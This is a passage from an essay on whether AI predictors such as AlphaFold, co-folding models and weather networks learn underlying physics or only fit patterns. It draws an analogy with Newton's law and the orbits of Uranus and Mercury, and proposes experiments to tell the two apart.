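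Newer models forecast cyclones better. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, which was trained partly on a special database of cyclones. It predicts a storm's path more than a day further ahead than the best global models can with the same accuracy, and it predicts intensity better than specialised physical models. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) compared three recent models on 178 cyclones and found that the versions in operational use improved forecasts in several respects. After a correction for differences in overall strength, they also reproduced the relation between wind and pressure in their fine-tuning data. But these results don't test whether a model can forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* also cites work by Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues that found substantial shortcomings in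 forecasting record-breaking weather.

### Proteins unlike those in the training data

AlphaFold 2 did surprisingly well on a similar test. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFold*, retrained it on much smaller and less varied collections of proteins. They scored its predictions from 0 to 1 by how well the distances between nearby parts of the chain matched the experimental ones. The fully trained network scored 0.91. One trained on only 1,000 protein chains scored 0.64, slightly above the 0.62 that the first AlphaFold, trained on more than 100,000, scored in 2018.

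To see how the network coped with unfamiliar shapes, they removed whole types of protein from the training data. Biologists sort the parts of proteins into 1,385 topologies, according to the path the chain takes, and group these into 42 broader architectures. After setting some types aside for testing, Ahdritz and colleagues trained networks on all the remaining types or on a fraction of them. The networks scored as follows on a standard set of recent proteins:

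| Share of types kept | 100% | 50% | 10% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topologies | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Architectures | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.59 |

Training was brief, so even the best scores are below 0.91. A network trained on a single protein architecture still scored nearly 0.6 on proteins with other architectures.

The two most common local patterns in proteins are helices, where the chain coils up, and sheets, where several stretches of it lie side by side. The most surprising result came from training one network on proteins made almost entirely of helices and another on proteins made almost entirely of sheets. Both networks scored above 0.7 on proteins that contain plenty of each pattern. In one protein, the helix-trained network put a sheet in roughly the right place, but not precisely enough for standard software to recognise it.

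This goes well beyond recalling known folds. Ahdritz and colleagues think the network learns mostly from local patterns, so it can assemble an unfamiliar overall shape from familiar pieces. That is more like translocation than deriving the shape from physics. The training sets for the helix and sheet experiment also contained a few examples of the supposedly missing pattern. Every network could still use clues from related proteins' sequences, which help even a program that has never trained on a structure.

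There is some evidence that AlphaFold contains physics too. Ahdritz and colleagues cite earlier work in which the fully trained network seemed to have acquired an implicit energy function, which roughly scores how physically plausible a structure is. The briefly trained networks had not. But if this function were complete, AlphaFold should also find the second shape of a protein that has two. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* reports that Bryant and Noé retrained AlphaFold 2 on data that excluded proteins' alternative shapes. The retrained network predicted 57% of these shapes correctly, mostly where the two shapes differed slightly or moderately, but it consistently failed on proteins that switch to a different fold.

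A more direct test is to change a protein so that physics requires a different answer. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tried this with AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. These four co-folding models predict the shape of a protein together with a smaller molecule attached to it.

Their main example was ATP, a molecule that supplies energy in cells, attached to a protein called CDK2. ATP has a negative charge, and positively charged amino acids help to hold it in a pocket in the protein. The researchers replaced all 11 amino acids whose side chains touch it. They also ran physical simulations to estimate how often ATP would stay in the pocket:

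| Replacement | ATP in the pocket, by simulation | What the four models predicted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | All put ATP in the right place |
| Glycine, the smallest amino acid | 42% | All left it there |
| Phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water | 0% | Two left it entirely in the pocket, and the others still favoured that area |
| Amino acids with opposite properties | 0% | ATP stayed in the pocket, in several cases with atoms overlapping |

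The last two results are clearly wrong, but the glycine result is not, since according to simulation ATP would still be in the pocket much of the time. Masters and colleagues then made the same changes to 285 other protein-molecule pairs. In more than half of the cases that AlphaFold 3 had originally got right, its prediction stayed the same after the pocket was disrupted.

The models did respond to some changes. Adding methyl groups to a glucose molecule blocks the bonds that hold it in place. When the researchers did this, Chai-1 moved the molecule out of its pocket immediately and AlphaFold 3 did so gradually. Masters and colleagues give a plausible reason for the failures. After 11 changes to a long chain, a database search will probably still find the same related proteins, so much of the models' input hardly changes. The mistake still counts against the models, because a model that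 had learned how charges attract would give more weight to the 11 amino acids next to the molecule than to the related proteins.

The evidence would be stronger if someone had made the altered proteins and measured the binding, because the simulations are approximate. But *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, a separate benchmark, also found that the accuracy of such models depends strongly on how similar a case is to their training data. All four models date from 2024, and Isomorphic Labs' 2026 system is much more accurate than AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of this kind. But better accuracy on real complexes doesn't guarantee a better response to altered ones.

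### Newton's law, Neptune and Mercury

Compact theories can also fail outside familiar cases. Astronomers tested Newton's law of gravitation in two such cases in the nineteenth century, and its predictions held in one but not the other.

Le Verrier successfully used Newton's law to predict where Neptune would be, working from a discrepancy of only about two arcminutes, or a thirtieth of a degree, between the predicted and observed positions of Uranus. In September 1846, Johann Galle found the new planet within one degree of the spot Le Verrier had calculated. This was partly luck, because Le Verrier's orbit for the planet was about a fifth too large. But he could do the calculation only because Newton's law applies to any body, including one that nobody has observed.

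Newton's theory was too rigid to fit Uranus's drift from its predicted orbit, and this was useful because the discrepancy gave astronomers a reason to look for Neptune. A large model fitted to Uranus's positions might have predicted them better, because its weights could have been adjusted to match the drift, but astronomers would then have had no discrepancy to prompt the search.

Mercury was the failure. The point where it comes closest to the Sun moves by about 575 arcseconds a century, and the pull of the other planets accounts for 532 of these, all but the familiar 43. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall suggested changing the exponent in Newton's law. If gravity weakens as 1/r^(2+δ), the closest point of an orbit advances by about πδ radians per revolution. Mercury completes 415 revolutions a century, and 43 arcseconds is 0.000208 radians, so

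δ = 0.000208/(415π) = 0.00000016.

An exponent of 2.00000016 therefore fits Mercury. But the Moon goes around the Earth more than 1,300 times a century, so the same exponent would move its closest point by about 140 extra arcseconds per century. By 1903 Ernest Brown's calculations of the Moon's motion had ruled this out. Hall had adjusted one parameter to fit one planet, and the result failed for the Moon, much as an overfitted curve fails on new data.

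General relativity gives the advance per revolution as

6πGM/[c²a(1 − e²)],

where M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, a is half the length of the orbit, and e is how stretched the orbit is. For Mercury this is 0.1035 arcseconds, or 43 a century. Astronomers had already measured every number in the formula for other reasons, so Einstein had nothing to adjust.

So a compact theory can also be wrong beyond the cases that made it convincing, and this was no easier to see from Newton's equations than from FourCastNet. A century of accurate predictions for the other planets had not shown that the law was exactly right. But Newton's theory still accounted for 93% of Mercury's shift, and the remainder was a precise number that any better theory had to match. The error in FourCastNet's cyclone forecasts depended on which storms the researchers had left out of the training data, so it is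 little help in working out what is wrong with how the network represents storms.

### An experiment that would separate the positions

Orbits would allow a fairer test of whether accurate predictors contain the law. Researchers could train networks on planets around single stars of many different masses. Some networks would receive long histories and others only the last three positions of each body, which is enough to work out the star's pull. Training would stop once all the networks predicted new single-star systems equally well. The researchers would then test them, without further training, on planets orbiting two stars. These orbits are not ellipses, but Newton's law applies to them unchanged.

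Giving a planet a sudden push would be easier but less informative than adding a second star. A network could handle the push if it had only stored how planets move from each position at each speed. With two stars, it would have to combine two pulls in a way that never occurred in its training.

If only the networks with short histories passed, Liu and colleagues' conjecture would be right, and equal accuracy on familiar cases would not show which networks contain the law. If all of them passed, there would be a strong case that good predictors discover laws. Hasson and colleagues' idea of direct fit suggests that all of them would fail, and that adding some two-star systems to the training data would help only with similar systems. For any network that passed, researchers could alter the activity that encodes the force and check whether the predictions change as Newton's law predicts.

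A laboratory version could test the co-folding models. Biologists would make several hundred altered proteins, each with the same number of changes in its pocket, and measure which ones still hold their molecule. They would choose a set in which half still hold it, and keep the results secret until the models' builders had submitted predictions. A model that relies only on the protein's family would predict that all of them hold the molecule and be right about half. A model that had learned how charges and shapes fit together should do much better.
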